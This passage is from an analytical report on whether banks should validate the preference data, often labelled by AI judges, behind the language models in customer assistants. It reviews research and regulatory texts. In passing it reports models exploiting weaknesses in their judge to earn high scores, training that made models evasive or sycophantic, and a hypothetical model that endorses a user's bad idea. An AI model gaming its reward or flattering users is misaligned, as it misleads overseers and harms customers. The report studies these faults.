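Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models that had learned from human labels. Training also had problems that are useful for a validator to know about. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the models it trained gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. With too much training, models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which could irritate a customer asking about a late fee.

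Human labels also caused problems in earlier work, where crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests and models trained on their choices became evasive.

Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared human and machine labels in isolation, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They call training on machine labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and they tested it on summarising posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. Human evaluators liked summaries from the models trained on human and machine labels equally. In helpful conversation, they preferred the model trained on machine labels 52% of the time, which was too close to 50% to count as a difference. In harmless conversation, they judged 88% of that model's answers harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as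 human labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training. This worked at least as well, but it leaves no preference file for a validator to inspect unless the developer logs the scores. They warn that in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment, labels from trained human experts should remain the gold standard. They do not mention banking, but advice on debt and retirement savings seems close enough for the warning to apply.

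Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, had a model label its own answers. They finetuned Llama 2 70B, an openly available model, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The improved model produced and judged the data for the next round. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

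The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the two rounds, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its answers also became more than twice as long, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed to the result. The researchers also compared answers to 50 instructions in a blind test, and their preferences agreed in direction with GPT-4's. The method did little to improve mathematics and logic, a weakness that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues left safety testing to future work, so their results are weak evidence for a model that talks to customers in arrears.

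### Pipelines from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, preference data could contain too many good answers. Ettinger and colleagues tried to improve their older pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the answers. A development version of Olmo 3 trained on the new data averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, no better than the 55.5 it reached with the old data. The researchers suspected that nearly all the answers were good, so the chosen and rejected ones barely differed. Always including answers from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and also using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

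The Olmo 3 pairs made without a judge take this idea further. They follow *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than the quality of either. Ettinger and colleagues found that training the reasoning version of Olmo 3 to imitate more output from Qwen3 32B made it worse, but training it to prefer the same kind of output over worse answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B improved it.

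The recipe may not generalize, though. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from those two Qwen models raised a small model's average on seven benchmarks by only 0.17 percentage points, while a more varied preference dataset raised it by 3.18. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, so a validator would still need evidence that the larger model usually gives the better answer when a customer cannot pay.

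OpenAI's models also wrote some of the text in Olmo 3's preference data. In part of the data on longer conversations, GPT-4o wrote the chosen final answer and GPT-3.5 wrote the rejected one.

According to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a judge on existing preference data, much of it from people, and on synthetic safety data. The training rewarded the judge for matching the recorded rankings and helpfulness scores. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a judge, built on a Qwen model, that compared every pair of answers to a prompt, which would mean 28 comparisons for eight answers. The developers adjusted the scores to favour shorter answers, as long as quality did not drop.

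Nvidia reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that as models grew more capable, they increasingly earned high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the judge, particularly when the judge was smaller. In response, it built a judge from an earlier, finetuned version of Ultra, so the labels count as self-generated.

Developers can give this judge written principles and change them between training rounds without retraining the judge. Its name and version therefore don't identify the standard it applied, so a validator would also need the principles used in each round.

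The chain is longer still in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Nvidia trained a separate model, the "alignment teacher", to converse well, using a new variant of the Ultra judge. The judge compared each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma 4, a Google model, and Nvidia used the average of its scores on several criteria. An average can hide a serious failing, since an answer that scores 1 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 on three other criteria still averages 4.

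Nvidia then trained the released Super model to imitate the alignment teacher and several other specialists. The Super model wrote an answer, the relevant teacher supplied a probability for each token, and training moved the Super model's probabilities towards the teacher's. This last stage used no preference labels. To find the source of the model's conversational manner, a bank would have to trace it from the released model to the teacher, then to the judge, then to the comparisons that trained the judge.

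In January 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude helps to rank possible responses, which suggests that the company still uses the idea behind Constitutional AI. The statement does not give the judge model's version, the filters or the number of preference pairs, all of which a validator would need.

### How often machine labels match human ones

| Study | Judge | Material | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
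| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large | Summaries | 78.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Small | Summaries | 73.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | Summaries | 62.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large | Helpful conversation | 69.1% |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large | Harmless conversation | 72.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, before training as a judge | General instructions | 65.1% |
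| Yuan and colleagues | The same model, after training as a judge | General instructions | 78.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | The same model, after two rounds of self-training | General instructions | 81.7% |

Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, and people agree with one another on such pairs of summaries only 73–77% of the time. Comparing the judge's best result on summaries with that human rate probably overstates how good the judge is, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the human annotator had expressed high confidence, and those pairs are presumably easier. Agreement was lower on conversation, which is closer to what a bank's assistant does.

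The rise to 81.7% is encouraging for self-generated data because the model became a slightly better judge without new human labels. However, the model was still poor at identifying the best answer. When its final version gave an answer full marks, people had ranked that answer first only 43% of the time.

These judges are now several generations old, and current ones probably agree with crowdworkers more often. But a higher rate of agreement would show only that a judge has learned crowdworkers' preferences, and a bank may care more about what its hardship specialists would choose.

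### Random and systematic label error

An agreement rate measures how often a judge errs, but not which labels it gets wrong. Suppose that 90% of true preferences favour answer A over answer B for a certain kind of question. If the judge flips 10% of labels at random, the share of labels that favour A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.52, so the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores shrinks by about a third, but A still ranks first.

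The same holds for other rates of random error. If p is the true share that favours A and e is the share of labels that flip, the recorded share q satisfies

$$q - 0.5 = (1 - 2e)(p - 0.5)$$

A larger file helps with this kind of error as long as fewer than half the labels flip, because q then stays on the same side of 50% as p. Even if 40% of labels flipped, 58% of the recorded labels would still favour A, and with a few thousand pairs the developer could be confident that the majority favoured A.

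Collecting more labels from the same judge model does not correct a consistent error. Suppose a customer in hardship could receive one of two answers. The better answer is short, explains the tax cost of an early withdrawal, and offers to connect the customer with someone who can arrange a payment plan. The other is a long list of options with the withdrawal near the top. People prefer the short answer 90% of the time, but in hardship cases the judge always prefers the long one. Every label then favours the worse answer, so the ranking is reversed, and a million more pairs would only make the reversed ranking look more certain.

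This would barely lower the overall agreement rate. If hardship cases are 5% of the file, and the judge agrees with people on 10% of those and 90% of the rest, its overall agreement is 86%, which is higher than any figure in the table above.

Some techniques that developers already use would reduce the damage without removing it. Limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, as Bai and colleagues did, would weaken the wrong preference but not correct it. Olmo 3's limit of 100 tokens would remove the pairs with the largest differences in length, but the judge could still pick the longer answer in every remaining pair. Developers also knew to look for a bias towards length, but they might not anticipate a judge that favours answers that sound confident or avoid mentioning fees.

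A more direct remedy is to have people relabel a small sample. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, describes work proving that, under some conditions, combining plentiful but biased machine labels with a limited number of good human ones recovers what people actually prefer. A validator could apply the same idea on a small scale. A random sample of 400 pairs from the file above would include about 20 hardship cases, and the bank's hardship specialists would probably disagree with the judge in about 18 of them. The validator could easily spot an error that large by reporting hardship cases separately, but would be very likely to miss it in a single average over all 400 pairs.

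## The case for validating the use and leaving the base model alone

A bank can rarely relabel a sample of its vendor's preference pairs, because few vendors share them. Some bankers think this matters little and that a bank should validate the application it has built, restrict what that application can do, and leave the base model to the vendor. This approach works well for an internal drafting tool whose output an employee checks. It is less convincing for an assistant that advises customers directly, because the bank's tests cover only the failures somebody thought of.

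### The argument from use

Validators judge a model against its purpose, and a base model has no single purpose. It may fix a programmer's script, summarise a lease and answer a customer in arrears. A tendency to go along with the user's suggestions might be harmless when fixing the script but harmful when answering the customer. Validators therefore have to specify a use before they can judge whether the base model is sound.

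The bank also cannot see inside the model, and seeing the training data might help a validator less than hoped. The developers of Olmo 3 had all of their own data, yet adding coding prompts lowered the model's coding scores. Preference pairs with neutral content have also produced sycophantic agreement. If developers have to train and test a model to find out what their data does, a bank's validator is unlikely to do better by reading the data, and testing the assistant's answers is more direct.

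Harm also depends on the use. Bad advice about retirement savings hurts someone only when a customer acts on it, and the bank controls much of what happens before then. It writes the assistant's instructions, supplies the product documents and decides which topics to block. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC warn that even a fundamentally sound model can carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it. A validator who found no problems in the base model would therefore still have most of the work left to do.

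Effective challenge is also a practical reason to validate only the use, because it requires validators to have enough influence to get a model changed. A validator can make the bank's own developers rewrite the assistant's instructions or withdraw the assistant, but very few banks could make a vendor retrain its model.

### Who holds this view

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a 2026 comment piece on Risk.net, quotes an unnamed head of AI at a large global bank as saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model" (another term for a base model). The speaker was discussing Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Most banks had classified Copilot and similar tools as productivity tools instead of models, which let them skip validation and deploy the tools quickly.

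Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi who proposes formal validation of generative AI before deployment, accepts part of the argument. He told Risk.net that base models are difficult to validate "in the traditional sense".

The productivity label is a poor application of the argument from use, though. Under that argument, a bank should test each use according to the harm it could do, whereas the label exempts every use of a product. An employee might ask Copilot to shorten an email and then to summarise a borrower's accounts for a loan decision. The second use deserves testing, but a bank that filed Copilot under office software may never find out about it. According to Risk.net's *Risk Management* page, 11 of 13 banks it canvassed decide whether to validate language models according to the level of risk, while Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validate them by default. Deciding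 by risk is closer to the argument from use, provided that the bank looks at how its staff use the models.

Banks also disagree about who should manage AI risk. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes one camp that assigns it to specialist model risk teams and another that treats it as an enterprise risk for senior leadership. The case for validating the use is compatible with either arrangement, but a bank that takes AI away from its model risk team still needs independent people who know how to design a test.

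### The Bank Policy Institute's position

The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large US banks, has published the most developed version of this view. In October 2025 it wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that the 2011 guidance was "not the appropriate framework under which to evaluate non-deterministic AI models", which can answer the same question differently each time. BPI blamed the guidance for delays of up to nine months in approving new or updated tools, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). It wanted regulators to confirm that some uses fall outside model risk requirements, including generative productivity assistants, natural language search and cybersecurity monitoring.

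BPI also asked supervisors to focus on real-world outcomes instead of procedural checklists, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. This request is looser than outcomes analysis, because a bank with no complaints so far could satisfy a supervisor who looks only at outcomes.

The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, made a similar request on the same day. It wanted examiners to focus on a model's actual risk outcomes, and complained that banks can face criticism of their model governance even when no harmful output has occurred or is likely. It viewed the 2011 guidance more favorably, calling it an effective foundation that needed clarification. Its objection is reasonable for a tool that sorts documents, but waiting for harmful output from a customer assistant means that customers discover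 the faults.

After SR 26-2 excluded generative AI, BPI restated its case in a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) wrote that oversight of base models may rely more on "outcome-based review, continuous monitoring and use-case level controls" than on full transparency into their workings. They said banks already expect more explanation of systems that deal with credit, customers or regulatory compliance than of low-risk productivity tools. Under BPI's position, then, a bank should still examine its customer assistant closely.

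One of the letter's reasons, that traditional validation is "ineffective" for non-deterministic models, is weak. Credit validators have always dealt with uncertainty by counting defaults, and a bank can likewise put one question to its assistant 300 times and count the bad answers. The two groups then describe how banks measure performance against the objectives and risk thresholds of each use, which is very close to outcomes analysis.

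Deciding which answers are bad is harder, since many replies to a customer in arrears could be acceptable. Anyone who tests a language model faces this problem, whether they test the application or the base model.

### Support in official texts

The OCC's advice to examiners to put consequences before sophistication fits this view well, as does much of the Financial Stability Board's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The FSB published its final report in October, according to a notice from the Bank of Japan.

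In the draft, the FSB assesses both materiality and risk for each use. Materiality is how important the use is to the institution's viability, critical operations and legal obligations. Risk is the harm the use could do to the institution or its customers. A use can be high-risk without being material, and the FSB gives the example of an AI agent that does a minor task but has access to a lot of sensitive data. A bank that assesses materiality and risk separately could rate its customer assistant as high-risk even though no loan portfolio depends on it.

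The FSB also suggests compensating controls for systems that a bank cannot fully explain, including when the vendor limits access to information. The bank can restrict the permitted uses, compare the system with others, test it under extreme inputs, or have people check more of its output. Where no verified correct answer exists, the FSB suggests using subject-matter experts as evaluators, and it prefers that institutions set pass marks before seeing the results. For the assistant, the bank could decide how many serious errors would stop the launch, then have hardship specialists mark its answers against written criteria.

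But the FSB wants good data governance even when a third party supplies the model, so it does not tell banks to leave the base model alone. If a bank cannot examine the data, the FSB suggests assessing the vendor's data governance and quality controls instead. If compensating controls cannot bring the risk within the bank's tolerance, the bank should consider a more explainable system, or one without AI, even if it performs worse.

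SR 26-2 gives only limited support for validating the use and leaving the base model alone. The agencies say that interpretability measures or benchmarking "may be more practical" than theoretical review, so a validator could, for instance, put the same questions about missed payments to two vendors' models and compare the answers. However, the remark comes from the passage on conceptual soundness, so it describes another way to examine a model's design and does not permit a bank to skip the examination. In the passage on vendor products, the agencies also favour understanding a model's development data. Both passages apply to the assistant only by analogy.

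### What the view implies for preference data

On this view, the origin of preference data matters only if it changes behaviour that the bank can measure. If a base model trained on human labels and one trained on a judge model's labels answer the bank's questions equally well, the bank has no reason to prefer the first. The experiments by Lee and colleagues make this plausible, since people liked helpful answers from models trained on the two kinds of label about equally.

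The validator would still want to know the common faults in machine-generated data, because they suggest what to test. Judge models often score long answers higher, for example, so the validator could check whether the assistant puts the payment plan after a long list of other options. If it does, the bank can instruct it to put the plan first and then retest. The bank can do this without establishing whether a judge model, a crowdworker or something else caused the fault.

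Preference data that the bank makes itself is different. If its developers finetune the assistant on pairs labelled by a judge model, those pairs are part of the application, and the bank can hardly claim that it has no access to them. In SR 26-2, the agencies expect a bank that customises a vendor's model to document, justify and evaluate the changes as part of validation. The FSB's draft gives a similar example, suggesting that institutions check the accuracy of data from a generative model before using it to train another model.

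Benchmarking is a problem for this view, because a bank that validates only the use still needs to know who labelled the preference data to choose a good comparison. For example, a bank might compare an assistant built on Olmo 3 Instruct with GPT-4.1, which judged about half of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs. If the two agreed, both might be right, or the assistant might have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes.

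The trade groups also seem to think that information about training data would be useful to banks. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers describe methods for determining data provenance as "nascent", and object to making banks responsible for information that vendors will not give them. Yet in the same letter they ask regulators to standardise what vendors disclose, perhaps through "nutritional labels" for data.

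### Failures that nobody thought to test

The main objection to testing only the use is that a test set covers only the failures someone thought of. Suppose the bank's specialists read 300 answers to randomly chosen questions about missed payments and find nothing harmful. They can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers to such questions is below about 1%. At 10,000 such conversations a month, this would still allow up to 100 harmful answers. More importantly, the result doesn't apply to kinds of conversation missing from the sample, such as one where a customer has already decided to withdraw the savings and wants encouragement. The FSB notes that small changes in wording can significantly change a language model's output, so the model may answer a reworded version of a tested question very differently.

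Knowing more about the preference data might help a validator find some of these gaps. Finding out how often machine-generated preferences cause faults that ordinary testing misses requires experiments, including ones in which researchers deliberately plant hidden faults.

Defenders of the view reply that a bank can reduce the number of situations its tests have to cover, for example by keeping the use narrow. If the bank wants its specialists to read 300 answers for each kind of question, cutting the assistant from 40 kinds to five reduces their reading from 12,000 answers to 1,500. Sharma recommends something similar for staff, a library of approved and validated prompts. Customers write their own prompts, however, so the bank would also have to test whether the assistant reliably recognises questions outside its permitted topics.

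Another way is **human review**, which Sharma calls "the single most important control" for risks such as hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. A reviewer can catch a mistake that no tester anticipated. But reviewers get used to approving things, and the FSB advises institutions to investigate cases where people consistently accept an AI agent's recommendations without changes. Review is a safeguard when an employee reads a draft before sending it, but nobody checks the answer to the customer with the overdue card before the customer sees it.

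Banks also seem to be growing less keen on this control. In *Navigating Artificial Intelligence in Banking*, the Bank Policy Institute (BPI, 2024) called human-in-the-loop validation especially important for generative AI. Two years later, in their letter to the FSB, BPI and the Institute of International Bankers warned regulators against prescribing human oversight, and said that banks often use AI tools to monitor all of an agent's activity instead of having people review a sample. This covers far more conversations, but the bank depends on one model to detect another's mistakes.

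Limits on actions are the best part of the reply because they work against faults that nobody has imagined. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot send a wrong payment, whatever it learned from its training data. These limits help less when the harm comes from the agent's advice. The bank could block the assistant from discussing retirement savings and have it transfer those customers to a person. If the block worked reliably, it would deal with the withdrawal problem, but only because somebody at the bank had already thought of withdrawals.

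## The case for validating the language model itself, training data included

A bank sets limits like these separately for each application, but dozens of its applications may run on the same base model. A fault in that model can affect all of them at once, which is the best argument for validating the base model as well as its uses. Whether the validator also needs the training data is less clear. The frameworks that bank specialists have published for generative AI cover a vendor's data only briefly and barely mention preference labels.

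### One fault in many applications

Suppose a bank runs 40 applications on one base model, including a customer assistant, a tool that summarises complaint calls and another that drafts credit memos. Each has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the faults arise independently, the chance that ten or more applications develop one in the same year is less than one in 100 billion. If every fault comes from the base model, there is a 1% chance that all 40 develop one together. The expected number of faulty applications is 0.4 a year either way, so a bank that rated each application separately would miss the difference. Credit validators deal with the same problem in recessions, when many borrowers default together.

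Real applications fall between these extremes, because each has its own instructions and controls. They may also show the same fault in different ways. A base model that agrees too readily with users might encourage a customer to withdraw retirement savings in one application and endorse a loan officer's optimistic view of a weak borrower in another. The teams responsible for the two tools would probably not guess that their problems had the same cause.

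Separate testing can also hide a fault that is rare in each application. Suppose the model goes along with a user's bad idea in one answer out of 200, and each of the 40 teams tests 100 answers. About 24 teams would see no such answer, and most of the others would see just one, which they could easily attribute to chance. The 4,000 answers together would contain about 20 such answers, enough for someone to notice a pattern.

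A bank could get part of this benefit without validating the base model, by recording which base model and version each application uses and pooling the test results by model. But someone has to be responsible for that work, and a team that validates only the assistant has no reason to look at the credit memo tool. A central review also spares 40 teams from researching the same vendor and gives the bank one place to decide whether to accept a new version.

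Different banks also use the same base models. The London Foundation for Banking & Finance's *It's Still Not Magic* (2026) warns that AI adoption by individual firms can create "shared points of failure" across the financial system, according to Corporate Adviser's *Financial services firms warned AI risks are becoming harder to manage*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) likewise extends its analysis from one institution's model risk to the whole system. A bank cannot measure that wider risk because it does not know which models its competitors use, but it can find out how much of its own business depends on each base model.

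### Risks outside the inventory

Pooling works only for applications in the bank's model inventory, and many language model tools are not in it, including Copilot at most banks. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) heard of similar gaps at a roundtable of model risk heads from ten banks and building societies working towards the UK's SS1/23. Participants also discussed the incentives to classify or declassify models to manage the burden of controls. These incentives may influence a tool's classification more than the harm it could do.

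Tools outside the inventory can still matter. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) points out that their output may influence business decisions even if it never directly affects the financial statements. *Generative AI in Financial Institution* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends treating AI models as high-risk by default and validating them before deployment and periodically afterward. A bank that started from that default would at least have a complete list of its AI tools, and could then reduce the work on those that turned out to be harmless.

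Few large banks have gone that far. In April 2026, Risk.net published a canvass of 13 banks in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*. Eleven of them, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided whether to validate based on the level of risk. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated even assistants such as Copilot by default, so some large banks evidently think such tools can be validated.

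However, a validator could validate Copilot by testing only the assistant's answers, without examining how OpenAI trained the underlying model. That would satisfy most people who want to validate only how the model is used. The canvass also took place before SR 26-2 replaced the old guidance, and either bank may have changed its policy since.

The Risk.net comment piece gives other banks a practical reason to copy the two. Supervisors often let industry practice mature and then write it into guidance, as they did with SR 11-7, so voluntary validation at several large banks could become an expectation for the rest. This is a guess, and the lighter tone of SR 26-2 is evidence against it.

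### Sharma's six-pillar framework

Krishan Kumar Sharma's proposal is stricter than the practice Risk.net found at Citi, where he works. Sharma (2026) sets out a six-pillar framework in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, published in the Journal of Operational Risk in March. He builds it on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and the internal control framework of COSO, a body that American accounting and finance associations sponsor.

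Sharma recommends that banks formally classify both "the GenAI system itself and the specific applications built upon it" as models, and validate them before deployment. The base model would then have its own entry in the inventory, and the bank could link every application to that entry. He also wants banks to move from back-testing outputs to "continuous supervisory overlays", presumably checks that run while the system is in use. Banks would also keep records of prompts that an auditor can follow.

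He concedes that validation of a generative application cannot be as exhaustive as validation of a deterministic model, which is why he also wants human review and approved prompts. He thinks validation is useful mainly because it identifies a system's weaknesses, so the bank knows where it needs the other controls.

The recommendation that matters most here, to classify and validate, has the least published evidence. Sharma writes that it rests on "real-time testing", but he withheld the results "for reasons of confidentiality". A bank's validators would not accept a credit model without seeing its test results, and other banks cannot check whether Sharma's tests support his advice.

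The paper reports a pilot on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents, in which structured governance cut the hallucination rate from 14.2% to 3.1%. The drop is too large to be due to chance. Since 14.2% of 100 excerpts is not a whole number, the rate probably counts something smaller, such as individual statements. But Sharma used the same 2023 version of GPT-4 throughout, so the improvement came from the controls around the model. The pilot therefore supports the case for validating the use of the model at least as well as it supports Sharma's case for validating the model itself. The rates are also a poor guide to current models, which are several generations newer.

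### What published frameworks ask about training data

*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025), adapts the elements of SR 11-7 one by one. For conceptual soundness, it recommends that validators study the literature on the base model, check data quality, review the prompts and finetuning settings, look for explanations of the output, test for bias, and consider whether a simpler method would be enough. For the customer assistant, that might be a menu of approved answers.

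Bhattacharyya and colleagues include a search for weak spots in their outcomes analysis. The validator groups test questions by meaning and measures performance in each group, which could catch a mistake that a judge model makes consistently about customers in hardship. The validator also makes small changes to the input, such as swapping in synonyms or adding misspellings, and checks that the answer keeps its meaning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept automated grading of the answers, provided that people check a sample.

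They ask much less about the vendor's data. They call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of a base model's training data, because vendors train on petabytes of it, and they see output filters as the only practical remedy for bias in that data. For a bank's own finetuning, however, they say validators should review the quality of the example answers, whether annotation was consistent and whether the sample adequately represents each type of example. These checks come close to asking who labelled the data, but they cover only examples to imitate, not preference pairs. They mention human feedback only as one way for developers to reduce toxic language.

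Pretraining text is too large to review, but preference files are far smaller, and a specialist could read a random sample of 400 pairs in a week or two. The obstacle to reviewing preference data is getting access to it.

In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Edinburgh conference paper, 2025), Breeden also advises banks not to try to audit proprietary base models, but to document finetuning data, prompts and "post-training interventions". That phrase covers preference tuning, although Breeden's guidance is about language models in general and does not single it out. Breeden also wants vendors to document the source and use of their finetuning data and to notify users of new versions. A validator could cite this when asking about preference labels, but would have to explain why the labels count as finetuning data.

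Breeden ranks monitoring above validation, partly on the grounds that language models keep learning from new data while in use. This overstates the problem, because most vendors' models stay fixed between releases, and mainly customers' questions change in the meantime. Sharma relies heavily on human review, and Breeden is more persuasive about its limits. Studies of airport screeners and of inspectors of weapons parts found that people miss more faults when faults are rare. If bank staff behave the same way, a rare fault in the base model will often get past them, which makes finding it before launch more valuable.

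The same paper urges banks to keep a fallback ready, such as trained call centre staff or a second model that already handles a small share of the work. The argument from shared faults implies that the second model should not have the same weaknesses as the first. Choosing a model from a different vendor does not guarantee this if one model judged the preference data used to train the other.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions*, most of them at Citigroup, designed their framework to fit SR 26-2. It has four steps:

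1. The bank decides whether to allow the use at all. It refuses any use where the system would decide or recommend outcomes for customers on its own, has no approved rule or process to anchor it, has an open-ended role, or escapes proper oversight.
2. It rates the risk by how close the output is to a business decision and how much a consumer could lose.
3. It checks the evidence that staff give the tool.
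4. It tests and monitors the output for accuracy, completeness, hallucination and similar qualities.

In their third step, Wang and colleagues apply SR 26-2's concern with data quality only to the documents a tool receives. A tool that summarises a validation report, for example, should receive the complete, approved version rather than a draft. They don't mention training data. They are strict about use, however, and require human approval before any output goes to a customer, so an assistant that replies directly to the customer with the overdue card would need an exception.

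| Framework | Vendor's training data | Bank's own finetuning data | Preference data and who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Study the literature on the base model; testing the data is "virtually impossible" | Check example answers for quality, consistency and coverage | Not asked; human feedback is only a remedy for toxicity |
| Breeden | Vendors should document finetuning data; banks should not try to audit the base model | Keep it and document it | Covered only by "post-training interventions" |
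| Wang and colleagues | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

Commerzbank's validation of Ava, an avatar that answers customers' questions, is the published case closest to the assistant. Cruz (2026), in *Editor's Letter*, describes a method that combines guardrails, rigorous testing, real-time monitoring and scenario assessment. The bank's team adopted it because the model is a black box. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* extends SR 11-7 with similar behavioural measures, such as how much the answers vary with the prompt, and applies them to a tool that reduces alerts in sanctions screening.

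Some proposals define the scope of validation more broadly. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) includes data and model design in the "full application stack" that a bank should validate. According to the consultancy iason, a report from the Alan Turing Institute treats the whole pipeline as the unit of risk and recommends that inventories cover complete workflows. A validator could reasonably read either proposal as including preference data, but a bank would still have to work out what to ask about it.

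### Testing a base model from its answers

A validator without the training data can still study the base model directly. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose a method that needs only the model's responses. The validator fixes a prompt and settings, runs the prompt many times in fresh sessions, and sorts the answers by meaning. The shares in each category form a distribution. The validator then changes the prompt, for instance by adding a fact about the customer, and measures how far the distribution moves:

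$$D(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} |p_i - q_i|$$

Here p_i is the share of answers in category i under the original prompt, q_i is the share under the changed prompt, and K is the number of categories. The distance D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

Suppose the validator asks the model the retirement savings question 200 times. The model suggests a payment plan in 80% of answers, refers the customer to a person in 18% and encourages the withdrawal in 2%. When the customer adds that they have already made up their mind, the shares become 55%, 25% and 20%. The distance between the two sets of shares is half of (0.25 + 0.07 + 0.18), or 0.25, so a quarter of the answers have moved to a different category.

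The distance does not show whether the change is harmful, so Garcia-Lorite and Merino also attach a cost to each category. If an encouraged withdrawal costs the customer $3,000 on average and the other answers cost nothing, the expected loss per conversation rises from $60 to $600.

A bank could look for shared faults by running the same two prompts on the base model without the bank's instructions, and then on each application that might receive such a question. If the shift appears everywhere, the base model is the likely source, whereas a shift that appears only in the assistant is more likely to come from the bank's own instructions.

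However, Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn that each result holds only for the model, prompt and settings tested, so a good result for the bare base model would not be enough to approve 40 applications with different instructions. They also consider exhaustive validation infeasible because people can phrase a task in so many ways, but they think testing before launch still reduces uncertainty about foreseeable behaviour. A review of the base model therefore adds to tests of each use but cannot replace them. Testing the base model also lets a bank look for many shared faults without seeing the training data.

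### When the vendor keeps the data

The main objection to validating the base model is that its conceptual soundness is harder to assess from the outside. A validator can compare past loans with current ones when reviewing a credit model. The equivalent for the assistant is to ask why the developers trusted a particular judge model to choose between answers about debt, which nobody at the bank can explain if the vendor keeps its records private. More tests of the assistant's answers would improve the outcomes analysis but would not answer this question, so a bank that called its base model fully validated would be claiming too much.

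A validator can record what the bank does not know as a finding, and the bank can limit the model's use accordingly. For the assistant, the validator might write that the bank does not know which judge labelled the preferences, what criteria it applied or whether anyone checked its choices in hardship cases. The bank would then let the assistant answer questions about fees and branch hours, but have it transfer customers in arrears to a person. It could lift the restriction if the vendor supplied the records, or if the bank's hardship specialists reviewed enough of the assistant's answers to be satisfied without them.

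This is a good answer to the banker who told Risk.net that nobody can validate a foundation model, because a failed attempt to establish something about a model still provides useful information about it. It also resembles what supervisors already suggest for models that banks cannot fully explain or back-test. But most vendors withhold the same records, so nearly every report would contain the same finding, which would be useful only if it sometimes changed what a bank did.

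The finding matters only if its consequences vary with the use. A missing record might be acceptable for a drafting tool but a reason to block one that advises on debt. This reasoning is close to validating the use, but the two views still differ on who has to produce evidence. A bank that validates only the use can launch the assistant once its test results look good, while a bank that also validates the base model counts gaps in its knowledge of the training against the assistant until someone fills them or shows that they don't matter for that use.

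A bank that compared models only by counting unknowns could also choose the worse assistant. Olmo 3, with its published training data, would have a much shorter list of unknowns than a closed commercial model, but the commercial model might give customers better advice.

Banks may get more of this information. Canadian banks will have a supervisory reason to ask for it once OSFI's E-23 takes effect. In the US, Crosman (2026) reports in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* that the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council's idea for a label describing data and its sources is starting to gain support. To help validate the assistant, such a label would have to name the judge model and its criteria, because a list of text sources would not show which model chose the better answers or on what basis.

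## The case for relying on developers' evidence, and what developers disclose

Only a base model's developer can say which judge labelled its preference data, because only the developer holds the data. Supporters of a third view of validation therefore want the bank to obtain evidence from the developer, through a contract, a disclosure law or an independent auditor, rather than guess at the training from the model's answers. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence so far has been thin. Leading developers' statements under California's disclosure law reveal almost nothing about preference labels. Much more is known about datasets published in full, including one in which outsiders found about 2,000 badly wrong scores.

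### What SR 26-2 expects of a vendor's model

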